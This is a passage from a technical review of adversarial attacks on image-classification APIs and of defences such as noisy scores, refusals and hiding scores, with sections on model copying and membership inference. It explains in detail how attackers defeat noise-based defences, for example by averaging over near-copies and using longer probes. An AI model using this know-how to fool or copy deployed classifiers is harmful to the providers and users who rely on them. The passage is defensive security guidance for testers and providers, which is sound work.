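False answers do the most damage during a binary search. Suppose the label changes 3 units from a cat photo and the attacker is searching between 0 and 10. The query at 5 should return another label, so that the attacker next searches between 0 and 5. If noise makes it return "cat", the attacker searches between 5 and 10 and never finds the boundary. HopSkipJump's binary searches each take 26 queries on an ImageNet picture. If one answer in 20 is false, only 26 percent of these searches get every answer right, although an error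 late in the search matters little because the remaining interval is tiny.

### Noise on every score

Random noise on the scores can also disrupt label-only attacks, if the service returns the class with the highest score after adding the noise. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise in the gap between two classes has a standard deviation of 0.014. This reverses a gap of 0.01 about 24 percent of the time and a gap of 0.05 about once in 5,000 times, so it rarely changes the label when the model is confident.

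In their 2021 paper, Aithal and Li tested this defence against targeted label-only attacks. The table shows the attacks' success rates for each standard deviation of the noise.

| Attack and data | No noise | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, MNIST | 100% | 76% | 7% | 5% |
| Sign-OPT, MNIST | 90% | 71% | 5% | 0% |
| OPT, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 67% | 33% | 25% |
| Sign-OPT, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 75% | 7% | 7% |
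| NES, ImageNet | 90% | 90% | 45% | 21% |
| Sign-OPT, ImageNet | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The second column of results is a reason to be cautious about the rest. Noise of one millionth changes a label only when the top two scores are within a few millionths of each other, yet it stopped about a quarter of the OPT attacks on MNIST. An attacker who searched less precisely would almost never send a query inside such a narrow band. The attacks ran at their default settings, which probably explain much of their failure. NES held up best against the smallest noise, perhaps because it already averages the answers to many noisy copies of each probe.

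### Noise only when the classifier is unsure

Stronger noise would disrupt attacks more but also change labels for ordinary customers. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, therefore add noise only when the top score is below a threshold. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3 for ImageNet, the success rates of four targeted label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, fell from 90 or 100 percent to zero.

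The test's definition of success makes this result weaker than it looks. An attack succeeded if its final picture had the target label, however large the change. A targeted attack starts from a photo that already has that label, so a success rate of zero means that every attack lost the label it started with. An attacker could avoid this by keeping a copy of the last picture confirmed to have the target label. The same definition gives adversarially trained networks a 100 percent failure rate, although they are meant to force attackers to make larger changes.

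The threshold also leaves part of the boundary unprotected. At the boundary, two classes tie for first place, so neither can score above 0.5, and only a threshold above 0.5 covers every such point. If "cat" and "fox" both score 0.45, a defence with a threshold of 0.3 adds no noise. On a filter with two classes, the top score never falls below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.3 would have no effect. The attacks may have failed because blends of two unrelated photos often get low scores for every class. An attacker could look for a stretch of boundary without noise by sending each picture a few times and avoiding those whose label varies.

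Where the noise applies, it can help an untargeted attacker. On ImageNet, the largest of the noise values on the 999 other classes averages about 0.32, so a picture with a top score of 0.2 keeps its label only about one time in eight. Any other label counts as a success for the attacker. Aithal and Li acknowledge that untargeted attacks are harder to stop, and they limit the size of the change in those tests.

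### Noise on the input

In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) also use a confidence threshold, but they change uncertain images before classifying them. The defence adds random noise to the pixels, crops and resizes the image at random, or compresses it as a JPEG. They tested the two random versions against PopSkipJump, an attack designed for unreliable labels, and allowed it to change each CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 3.

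| Pixel noise of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 47% |
| When confidence is below 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| When confidence is below 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| Always | 82% | 71% |

The threshold clearly preserves ordinary accuracy, but the figures under attack are hard to trust. They come from only 100 pictures, and the same undefended network scored 47 percent in one set of runs and 41 percent in another. The attack was also allowed to change each picture by up to 3, which is generous. In another group's test, HopSkipJump reached a median change of about 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 network after 30,000 queries, so an attack with 20,000 queries should have fooled the undefended network on nearly every picture.

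This may be because PopSkipJump returns its best estimate of a point on the boundary, which can lie slightly on the side with the correct label. The PopSkipJump paper corrects for this by moving each result to the true boundary before measuring the distance. Zimmer's group required the returned picture to have a wrong label, which would reject about half of these estimates. An attacker would move the picture a little farther in the same direction.

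On ImageNet, PopSkipJump failed on 97 percent of undefended pictures, even with a limit of 21. The attack sets its probe length to $\sqrt d/100$ times the distance to the original. The probe is therefore about half that distance on CIFAR-10 but nearly four times that distance on a 224-by-224 picture, which may be why the attack failed. Adding pixel noise to every picture reduced accuracy under attack from 97 to 91 percent. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the drop to noise changing labels more easily when there are many classes.

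An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 83 percent of pictures correctly under the same attack, compared with 43 percent for the threshold defence with random cropping. Both were about 91 percent accurate without an attack.

### Spoiling suspected probes

*PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli et al., 2021) tries to detect the queries that attackers use to estimate a direction. A small second network uses the classifier's three highest scores, in order, to predict whether a picture is such a query. When it flags a picture, the service returns the second most likely label half the time. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 2.2 percent of ordinary pictures and missed 2.4 percent of these queries from the HopSkipJump attack.

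The next table gives the median ℓ2 change after 50,000 queries in untargeted attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, PredCoin | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, PredCoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.13 | 1.12 | 2.71 | 10.18 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.10 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 9.20 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 7.21 |

On ImageNet, PredCoin forced HopSkipJump to make a change nearly nine times as large, with an ℓ2 size of 7.21. That is still only about 5 brightness levels per pixel value, which most people would not notice. The defence did better under an ℓ∞ limit, where HopSkipJump's median change rose from 0.006 to 0.122, or 31 brightness levels.

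### Refusing to answer

A provider can also return "unknown" for uncertain pictures. The HopSkipJump paper proposed this, and Guo and colleagues report that it works against targeted attacks but not untargeted ones. Consistent refusals replace the boundary between "cat" and "fox" with two boundaries, one between "cat" and "unknown" and one between "unknown" and "fox". An attacker can follow the second boundary with an ordinary label-only attack, although the model has to classify the resulting picture as a fox with more confidence. A provider should therefore check whether targeted attacks still fail when the attacker treats "unknown" as one more label.

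### Averaging over unreliable labels

An attacker facing random labels can repeat each query and take a majority vote. Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.6. The number of right answers in $n$ tries averages $0.6n$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.24n}$. For the vote to be right 95 percent of the time, the average has to exceed $n/2$ by about 1.645 standard deviations:

$$0.1n\ge1.645\sqrt{0.24n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge 65$$

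An exact binomial calculation gives a majority vote a 94.9 percent chance of being right with 65 tries and 95.2 percent with 67, so the attacker needs 67 to reach 95 percent. Voting at all 26 steps of a binary search would take 1,742 queries, and about one vote in 20 would still be wrong.

Repeating each probe and taking a majority vote wastes queries when the attacker only wants a direction. If each label is right with probability $p$, the expected contribution of each probe is multiplied by $2p-1$, so the attacker needs $1/(2p-1)^2$ times as many probes to match the accuracy of reliable labels. When $p$ is 0.6, that means 25 times as many queries if every probe goes in a new direction. Voting 67 times on each probe takes about 82 times as many queries for the same accuracy.

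As with noisy scores, the attacker can save even more queries by using a longer probe. With noise of 0.01 on the scores, a label is right 60 percent of the time when the true gap is 0.0036. A probe ten times as long would typically widen the gap to about 0.036, and the label would then be right more than 99 percent of the time. The attacker would need hardly any extra queries, as long as the boundary does not bend much over that distance.

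### How PopSkipJump does it

*PopSkipJump* turns these ideas into a complete attack. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the attacker's picture and the original:

$$p(x)=\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\,\sigma\big(s(x-z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the position of the boundary, $s$ is how sharply the label changes there, and $\epsilon$ is the share of false answers far from the boundary. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each round has three steps:

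1. **Search.** Start with a range of possible values for $z$, $s$ and $\epsilon$. Query the point whose answer should reveal most about them, update their probabilities, and repeat. Stop when further searching would save fewer probes than it costs.
2. **Estimate the direction.** Use the estimated noise to calculate how many probes would match HopSkipJump's accuracy with reliable labels, and send that many. The probes are about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's on CIFAR-10.
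3. **Step.** Move in the estimated direction without checking the label, since the next search can correct an overshoot.

In a test on 500 MNIST digits, the classifier replaced a fixed share of its labels with other labels chosen at random. The table gives the median distance to the boundary in the paper's units, with the median number of queries in brackets.

| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three |
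|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 (14,270) | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) |
| 5% | 0.63 (17,856) | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) |
| 10% | 0.65 (17,931) | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) |

When one label in ten was replaced, PopSkipJump needed only 26 percent more queries than with reliable labels, while HopSkipJump's adversarial examples ended up six times as far from the original inputs. A tester who ran only HopSkipJump would have mistaken this noise for a strong defence.

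The paper also tested pixel noise, random cropping and dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. These defences made little difference to the distance an attacker could eventually reach, and the paper concludes that they offer "almost no extra robustness" against decision-based attacks. But they can increase the number of queries an attacker needs, and at the highest noise levels one attack could need a million. A provider can therefore claim that heavy noise makes attacks take more queries, provided it measures the increase with an attack like this one.

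### When repeating the query does not help

PredCoin swaps the label of a flagged picture with probability $p = 0.5$. This makes $2p-1$ zero, so no amount of averaging reveals which side of the boundary the picture is on. But an attacker can still find where the defence is active by repeating queries, because a flagged picture has only a $(1/2)^4$ chance, or about 6 percent, of getting the same label five times in a row.

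Guo and colleagues found that an attack defeats the defence if it sends each query at least five times. The attacker appears to follow the edge of the unreliable region instead of the true boundary. But they argue that a service can easily detect identical queries, and that the final pictures fool the classifier only half the time. An attacker who can submit a picture twice would still succeed 75 percent of the time.

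To counter this, they make the noise depend only on the input. The service adds up the outputs of the classifier's first layer and swaps the label if the last digit of the sum is even. The same picture then always gets the same answer, so sending it 67 times reveals no more than sending it once. In their tests, repeating a query no longer helped the attacker in most settings.

An attacker would instead send slightly different copies, as they would against rounded scores. Changing one pixel by one brightness level should change the last digit unpredictably, so each copy gets a new draw. The attacker can then average over the copies or check whether their labels vary. Attackers don't need to change how they estimate directions, because every probe is already a different picture. The published test used identical copies, so it does not show how well PredCoin would withstand this attack.

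Fixed noise also gives the attacker repeatable errors, which random noise does not. A near-copy that gets a wrong label will get the same one on every query until the provider changes the model or the rule. The detector uses the three highest scores and has no information about which class is correct, so it should flag pictures on both sides of the boundary. Some of the mislabelled pictures may therefore be closer to the original photo than any picture that fools the undefended classifier.

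### The customers who receive the noise

The accuracy losses below come from different networks, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Defence | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.01 on every score | almost none | almost none |
| Boundary Defense, threshold 0.7 (CIFAR-10) or 0.3 (ImageNet) | almost none | 0.5 to 1.5 points |
| Pixel noise of 0.05, threshold 0.8 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (ImageNet) | 1 point | 2 points |
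| Pixel noise of 0.05 on every picture | 13 points | 5 points |
| PredCoin | 1.2 points | 6.3 points |

The average loss understates the loss on the pictures a defence singles out. PredCoin changes the labels of at most half the pictures it flags, so a loss of 6.3 points means it flagged at least 12.6 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. If Boundary Defense adds noise to 5 percent of pictures, a loss of 1 point overall is a loss of 20 points on those pictures, which are likely to be the unusual or ambiguous ones.

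Aithal and Li justify the threshold of 0.3 by calculating that a classifier with 1,000 classes is almost always wrong when it gives the true class a score below 0.32. But their calculation assumes that no other class scores above about 0.0007, in which case a score of 0.3 would always be the highest and the classifier would be right. Zimmer's group found that about a fifth of correctly classified ImageNet pictures were classified with confidence below 0.5, so low confidence doesn't reliably indicate a wrong answer.

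### Testing a noisy interface

A tester should first run the attack with the defence switched off. If it fails on many undefended pictures, as PopSkipJump did on ImageNet, its failure on the defended classifier says nothing about the noise. Once the attack works, the tester can adapt it:

- Run PopSkipJump, and try several probe lengths.
- Spread queries over slightly different pictures as well as repeating identical ones.
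- Use varying labels to find the edge of the noisy region, and attack that edge.
- Send each final picture at least 20 times and report how often it succeeds. If the noise is fixed for each input, send near-copies too.

Boundary Defense's published tests of adaptive attacks changed only the query limit and the step size. Neither change lets the attacker average out the noise.

The tester also needs a control with random changes of the same size, especially for untargeted attacks. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) shows that this control is useful even without a noise defence. HopSkipJump, with about 600 queries per input, overestimated the distance to the boundary for 22 to 27 of 28 inputs that random noise had already shown to be closer, probably because its binary search stopped at a distant crossing. The paper recommends several restarts alongside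 the random control.

Some attacks largely avoid the noisy region. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) starts from a photo of the target class and changes whole regions of it, without estimating the boundary's direction. Its early queries can stay well inside the target class, where confidence is too high to trigger a threshold-based defence. An image prepared on a substitute model may also not trigger the defence if the target model misclassifies it with high confidence. The Boundary Defense study excluded transfer attacks, so a provider has to test them separately.

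The tester should report the share of legitimate inputs that trigger the defence, and the accuracy on those inputs with the defence on and off. The test set should include blurred, dark and unusual pictures that people can still label reliably, because testing only on clear photos would make the noise seem almost harmless.

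## Weighing the cost to legitimate users and choosing an output

Hiding or rounding scores affects every customer who uses them, while noise near the decision boundary affects only those whose inputs trigger it. How much customers lose when scores are hidden or rounded depends on what they use the scores for.

### Thresholds and human review

Many services leave the final decision to the customer. Amazon's face-matching service returns a similarity score from 0 to 100, and the customer sets the minimum score for a match. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* gives example thresholds of 95 for checking identities and 80 for finding people in photos and videos. Microsoft's *Image Analysis transparency note* tells customers to test thresholds on their own labelled pictures. It also describes accepting confident results automatically and sending the rest to a person. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*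 says Amazon's service can do this too.

The choice of threshold can greatly affect the number of false matches. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's service to compare photos of the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and the service wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the default threshold of 80 was wrong for this purpose and recommended 99, as quoted in *Amazon recommends 99 or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre). Amazon then reran the test on a collection 30 times as large and reported no false matches, according to *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (Route Fifty, 2018). If the service had returned only "match" or "no match" at 80, customers couldn't have applied the stricter threshold.

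Breast screening provides better evidence of how useful scores are. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from a radiologists' society, describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past exams. Sarah Verboom and colleagues chose thresholds on half the exams and tested them on the other half. The model alone handled the 38 percent of exams on which its certainty was high, and two radiologists read the rest. The detection rate and the share of women called back were almost the same as for radiologists alone, with 6.6 cancers detected per 1,000 exams compared with 6.7.

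The model in that study returned a probability of cancer and an estimate of its own uncertainty. Verboom warns that the probability alone is not always a good guide to certainty, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. A provider who returns exact scores may therefore still not give customers what they need.

Once a clinic has chosen its thresholds, it may need only a few score levels. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a product with four preset thresholds on 10,889 women in Scotland. They compared 17 ways of working that combined these thresholds differently, partly in simulation. The main one would find 10.4 percent more cancers and cut readings by up to 31 percent. Another would cut readings by 44 percent but miss one cancer that the usual two readers found.

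Preset thresholds are harder to correct when conditions change. The product flagged 14.6 percent of exams in this study, up from 13.0 percent in an earlier one at the same site. The vendor had recommended recalibrating it, but the researchers didn't have time. A clinic with exact scores could compensate by moving its threshold slightly, while a clinic with only four levels has to move it by a whole level.

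Scores may also help the people who review a model's decisions. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human readers overruled the model on some cancers it had correctly flagged. The study suggested showing a confidence value for each suspicious area, but didn't test whether this would help.

### A threshold example

Suppose a missed case costs a customer 20 times as much as a false alarm. If the probability of a real case is $p$, ignoring it costs $20p$ on average and acting on it costs $1-p$. The customer should act when

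$$20p>1-p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\tfrac{1}{21}\approx0.048$$

A yes-or-no label normally switches at a probability of 0.5, so the customer would ignore every case between 0.048 and 0.5. At 0.3, ignoring the case costs 6 on average and acting on it costs 0.7.

Rounding does less damage here than one might expect. A score of 0.048 becomes 0.0 with one decimal and 0.05 with two. But a customer with one-decimal scores can still act on everything printed as 0.1 or more, which covers every true score of at least 0.05. By coincidence, that is almost exactly the right threshold.

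Suppose a customer has 1,000 cases with accurate probabilities: 450 at 0.002, 450 at 0.018, 60 at 0.10, 30 at 0.30 and 10 at 0.80. The table gives the lowest average loss the customer can achieve with each format, counting a false alarm as a loss of 1.

| Output | A miss costs 20 | A miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 257 | 699 |
| Two decimals | 257 | 699 |
| One decimal | 257 | 968 |
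| Label only | 482 | 968 |

When a miss costs 20, the label-only customer's total cost is nearly twice that of the others. When a miss costs 200, the right threshold is about 0.005. Rounding to one decimal place gives both large groups a score of 0.0, so the customer cannot tell them apart and has to act on all 1,000 cases. The rounded scores are then no more useful than the label.

Two decimals will be enough for most customers, partly because few of them have enough data to check a third. To tell whether cases scored 0.05 are real 4.5 or 5.5 percent of the time, a customer would need thousands of labelled cases with that score. Customers who predict rare, expensive events are an exception, because the difference between 0.001 and 0.004 matters to them. A provider can serve them with a few levels spaced more closely near zero, but a targeted attacker could then see early progress that ordinary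 rounding hides.

A provider can also return only labels and set them using the customer's threshold. If that threshold is 0.048, a label that switches there supports the same decision as an exact score. The threshold should be an account setting that customers can change only occasionally, so that they can't recover the score by varying it.

### When the class that matters ranks low

A top-k list can leave out the one class the customer cares about. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier scores three harmless conditions at 0.52, 0.25 and 0.12, melanoma at 0.06, and a fifth condition at 0.05. With the same costs as before, the melanoma score is high enough to act on, but a top-3 list omits it. The three listed scores add up to 0.89, so the customer can work out that melanoma scored at most 0.11, which isn't enough to decide whether to act.

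At most 20 classes can score above 1/21, since 21 of them would add up to more than 1. A list of the top 20 would therefore always include any class the customer should act on, but it would reveal many scores just to make sure of including one. It would be better to let the customer register the classes that matter and return scores for those, whatever their rank. An attacker who wants to hide a melanoma would then see the score they need, so this option suits services that know their users.

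Short lists work well when a person makes the final choice. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* recommends that someone review the ranked list of candidates from a face search, and customers can choose the length of the list.

### Combining, checking and auditing

Customers who combine several models lose information when each model returns only a label. If three models give "banned" scores of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, a majority vote allows the picture, while the average score of 0.62 bans it. The average is not always better, but customers who receive only labels can't compute it.

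To check calibration, a customer groups past answers by score and counts how many were right in each group. Scores rounded to one decimal place are enough for a rough check. With labels alone, the customer can measure overall accuracy but can't tell which answers to trust.

A bias audit compares error rates between groups of people, and its result applies only at the threshold tested. AWS cites an outside laboratory's test of its face matching on six groups defined by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, the highest error rates for any group were about one genuine match in 3,600 rejected and about one false match per million. The photos were sharp, well lit and unobstructed. A customer who uses a threshold of 80 on blurry photos would need the scores to repeat the audit under those conditions. Microsoft points its customers to Fairlearn, an open-source package for such checks.

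Low scores can also be a sign that a classifier is receiving inputs unlike those it was trained on, such as pictures from a new camera. A customer can track the average top score from week to week and investigate if it drops. This check can miss such a change, because a network may give unfamiliar pictures high scores. AWS also advises retesting the classifier periodically, which works even when the service returns only labels but requires newly labelled data.

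### Copying the model

Providers also restrict scores to stop customers from copying a model instead of paying for it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how easy copying can be when a service returns exact scores. A two-class logistic regression computes its score $p$ from the input $x$ with a set of weights $w$ and a constant $\beta$:

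$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

Each query gives the attacker one linear equation. With $d$ input values there are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries usually reveal the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues used a ten-class version of this method to copy a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost 7 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

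Hiding the scores made copying a model slower, but it was still cheap. The next table gives the average number of queries needed to copy a model from labels alone, and what they would cost at Amazon's price at the time, $0.10 per 1,000 queries.

| Target | Queries | Agreement with the original | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class linear models | 827 | over 99% | $0.08 |
| Linear models with more classes | 26,000 | over 99.9% | $2.60 |
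| Small neural networks | 108,200 | 99.2% | $10.82 |

The attack on the digit classifier took 65,000 queries without scores, 100 times as many as with them, and would still have cost only $6.50. But these models were tiny. The neural networks had about 1,100 parameters on average, while modern image classifiers have millions.

Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimals didn't hinder the equation-solving attack at all. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than copying the model from labels alone. An attacker can reduce the effect of rounding by choosing inputs with scores near 0.5, where rounding hides least, and by collecting more equations than unknowns so that the errors average out.

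Rounding protected decision trees better. The attack on trees relies on the exact score to identify which branch an input has reached, but rounding gives many branches the same score. For most of the trees tested, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to severely weaken the attack.

Later work extended copying to larger networks. In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) started with no pictures from the target's task. They sent random noise, trained a substitute on the answers, used it to generate more informative pictures, and repeated the process. When the target returned only the top-1 class and its score, they divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. The table shows the copies' accuracy on test pictures. SVHN consists of house numbers and KMNIST of handwritten Japanese characters.

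| Data | Original model | Copied from all scores | From two decimals | From the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.9% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| KMNIST | 95.7% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Rounding to two decimals made almost no difference. The copy of the MNIST model improved by nearly 5 points, which suggests that results vary by several points from run to run. When the model returned only the top score, the attacker's copy did 11 points worse on CIFAR-10. The average loss that Yuan and colleagues emphasise, just 2.86 points, includes the two easiest datasets, where the copies got better.

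The number of queries was a bigger obstacle than the format. Copying a CIFAR-10 model took about 750 million queries, which Yuan and colleagues price at $187,500. At 1,800 requests a minute, the queries would take more than nine months. For a task this simple, hiring experts and collecting data would clearly cost no more, although Yuan and colleagues argue that copying the model is cheaper. An attacker who already has suitable pictures would need far fewer queries.

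Label-only copying is still an active research topic. *LoMime* (2026) trains a copy of a model from labels alone, then uses the copy to find out which records the original was trained on, without querying the original again.

### Finding out who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a classifier only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they had cancer. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to records they were trained on, so hiding the scores looks like an obvious defence.

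Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that returning only labels doesn't work well as a defence against membership inference. A confident prediction is usually far from the decision boundary, and an attacker can measure that distance from labels alone with HopSkipJump. For data other than images, the researchers added random noise to each record and counted how often the label stayed the same.

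In the table, half the tested records came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The simplest attack is to guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly.

| Data | Simplest attack | Attack with scores | Attack with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
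| Hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Location records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Hiding the scores reduced the attacker's accuracy by less than 4 points in every case. The study also tested MemGuard, a defence that alters the scores without changing the label. On the four non-image datasets, MemGuard made the score-based attack no better than guessing but had no effect on the label-only attack.

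These models had memorised much of their training data. The simplest attack's accuracy is 50 percent plus half the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data, so an attack accuracy of 83.5 percent on CIFAR-100 implies a gap of 67 points. A better-trained model reveals less about which records it was trained on. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* concludes that, when the target model is trained realistically, a leading score-based attack is less effective than earlier work suggested and its positive results are less reliable.

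The number of queries needed for label-only membership inference has fallen sharply since 2020. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per picture, at a cost of 25 cents, to match the score-based attack. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* reports better results with 5 to 30 queries. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) needed only one in *OSLO*. Their attacker trains several models on similar data and changes the picture just enough to fool models that have never seen it. If the target model still gives the right label, the picture was probably in its training data.

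On CIFAR-10, 96.2 percent of the pictures that this attack identified as training data really were, compared with at most 71.4 percent for older label-only attacks. These figures are for settings that may find little more than 1 percent of the training pictures, which for this model would be about 250 of 25,000. A limit on queries would not stop the attack, which can expose a few people with high confidence but misses most.

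Other outputs can leak membership too. *XposedMIA* (2026) exploits the explanations that some services return with their predictions. Label-only attacks exist for language models, although two of the tests in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) did barely better than guessing on most kinds of text.

For safety classifiers, such as filters for harmful content, *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) argues that attackers who can see scores should concentrate on examples near the decision boundary. If that is right, the scores customers most want, those for borderline cases, also expose the most about the training data.

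A provider worried about membership inference should address it mainly during training. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only very strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, and differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model, consistently reduced how much the model leaked about membership. Both made the classifier less accurate, though the drop was small when they combined differential privacy with a model pretrained on other data.

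### Who should see the scores

The people who pay for a classifier are often different from the people who want to fool it. A website that checks uploads needs scores to decide which pictures its moderators should review, but uploaders only need to know whether the site accepted their picture. If the website gets the score and uploaders get only the decision, legitimate users still have nearly everything they need, and the most likely attackers see only a label.

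Microsoft's identity check withholds some scores even from the business. According to *Using Face Check with Verified ID*, the business receives the match score if the person passes and only an error if they fail. An impostor working with a dishonest business therefore can't see a failing score rise towards the threshold. The document's example score, 86.314159, has far more digits than are needed to set a threshold.

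When outsiders can call the service directly, a provider could offer tiered access, with labels for everyone and scores for approved customers. Microsoft already limits its celebrity recognition feature this way. Most customers would lose little, and those who need scores would have a contract and an account they don't want to lose. The provider could also monitor a small number of approved accounts more closely than thousands of anonymous ones.

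The main argument against tiers is that all customers use the same model. An adversarial example built with scores from one approved account works against the model for every customer, so a single stolen or resold account defeats the restriction. Approval also takes time, which hurts small companies and researchers most, and it lets a provider decide who can scrutinise its model. The ACLU might not have been able to test Amazon's face matching if it had needed Amazon's permission to see the scores.

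Tiered access makes sense when the customers who need scores are identifiable organisations, such as hospitals, and the likely attackers are members of the public. If anyone with a credit card can get approval, tiers add paperwork but little protection. A provider that uses tiers should give independent auditors access on published terms and have no right to veto their findings.

### A procedure for choosing

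1. **List the decisions.** Ask customers what they do with each answer and what their mistakes cost. Work out the thresholds they need, including for classes that rarely rank first.
2. **Separate the audiences.** Decide what the end user, the ordinary customer and the approved customer each need to see. Check that an end user can't obtain a score through an error message, a sorted list or an adjustable threshold.
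3. **Find the coarsest output that works.** On labelled data from real customers, compare the cost of their mistakes with exact scores, two decimals, a few levels and a label. Choose the coarsest format that adds little cost. Customers may need exact scores while they set their thresholds and only levels afterwards.
4. **Keep the exact scores in a log.** Record the account, time, model version, exact scores and returned answer, along with a fingerprint of the input that can reveal near-copies. This lets the provider investigate attacks, complaints and changes in accuracy without showing everyone the scores. The log is itself sensitive, so limit who can read it and delete old entries.
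5. **Test before claiming security.** Attack the actual model both with exact scores and with the chosen format. Claims about copying or membership need their own tests.
6. **Repeat the tests** when the model or the output changes, and when someone publishes a much cheaper attack.

For some common services, the procedure might lead to these choices:

| Service | End user sees | Customer sees |
|---|---|---|
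| Upload filter on a public website | Accepted or rejected | Score to two decimals |
| Face check for logging in | Pass or fail | Score to two decimals, only after a pass |
| Breast-screening software | Nothing directly | Probability and uncertainty, or several tested thresholds |
| Photo tagging open to anyone | Labels | Labels with a few confidence levels |

A provider should make its security claims specific enough for someone else to check, rather than just saying that its service is secure because it returns only labels. It could name the attacks it ran on the current model and report how many queries they needed with and without scores. A customer can then judge whether the extra queries would deter attackers, and whether that protection is worth losing the scores.
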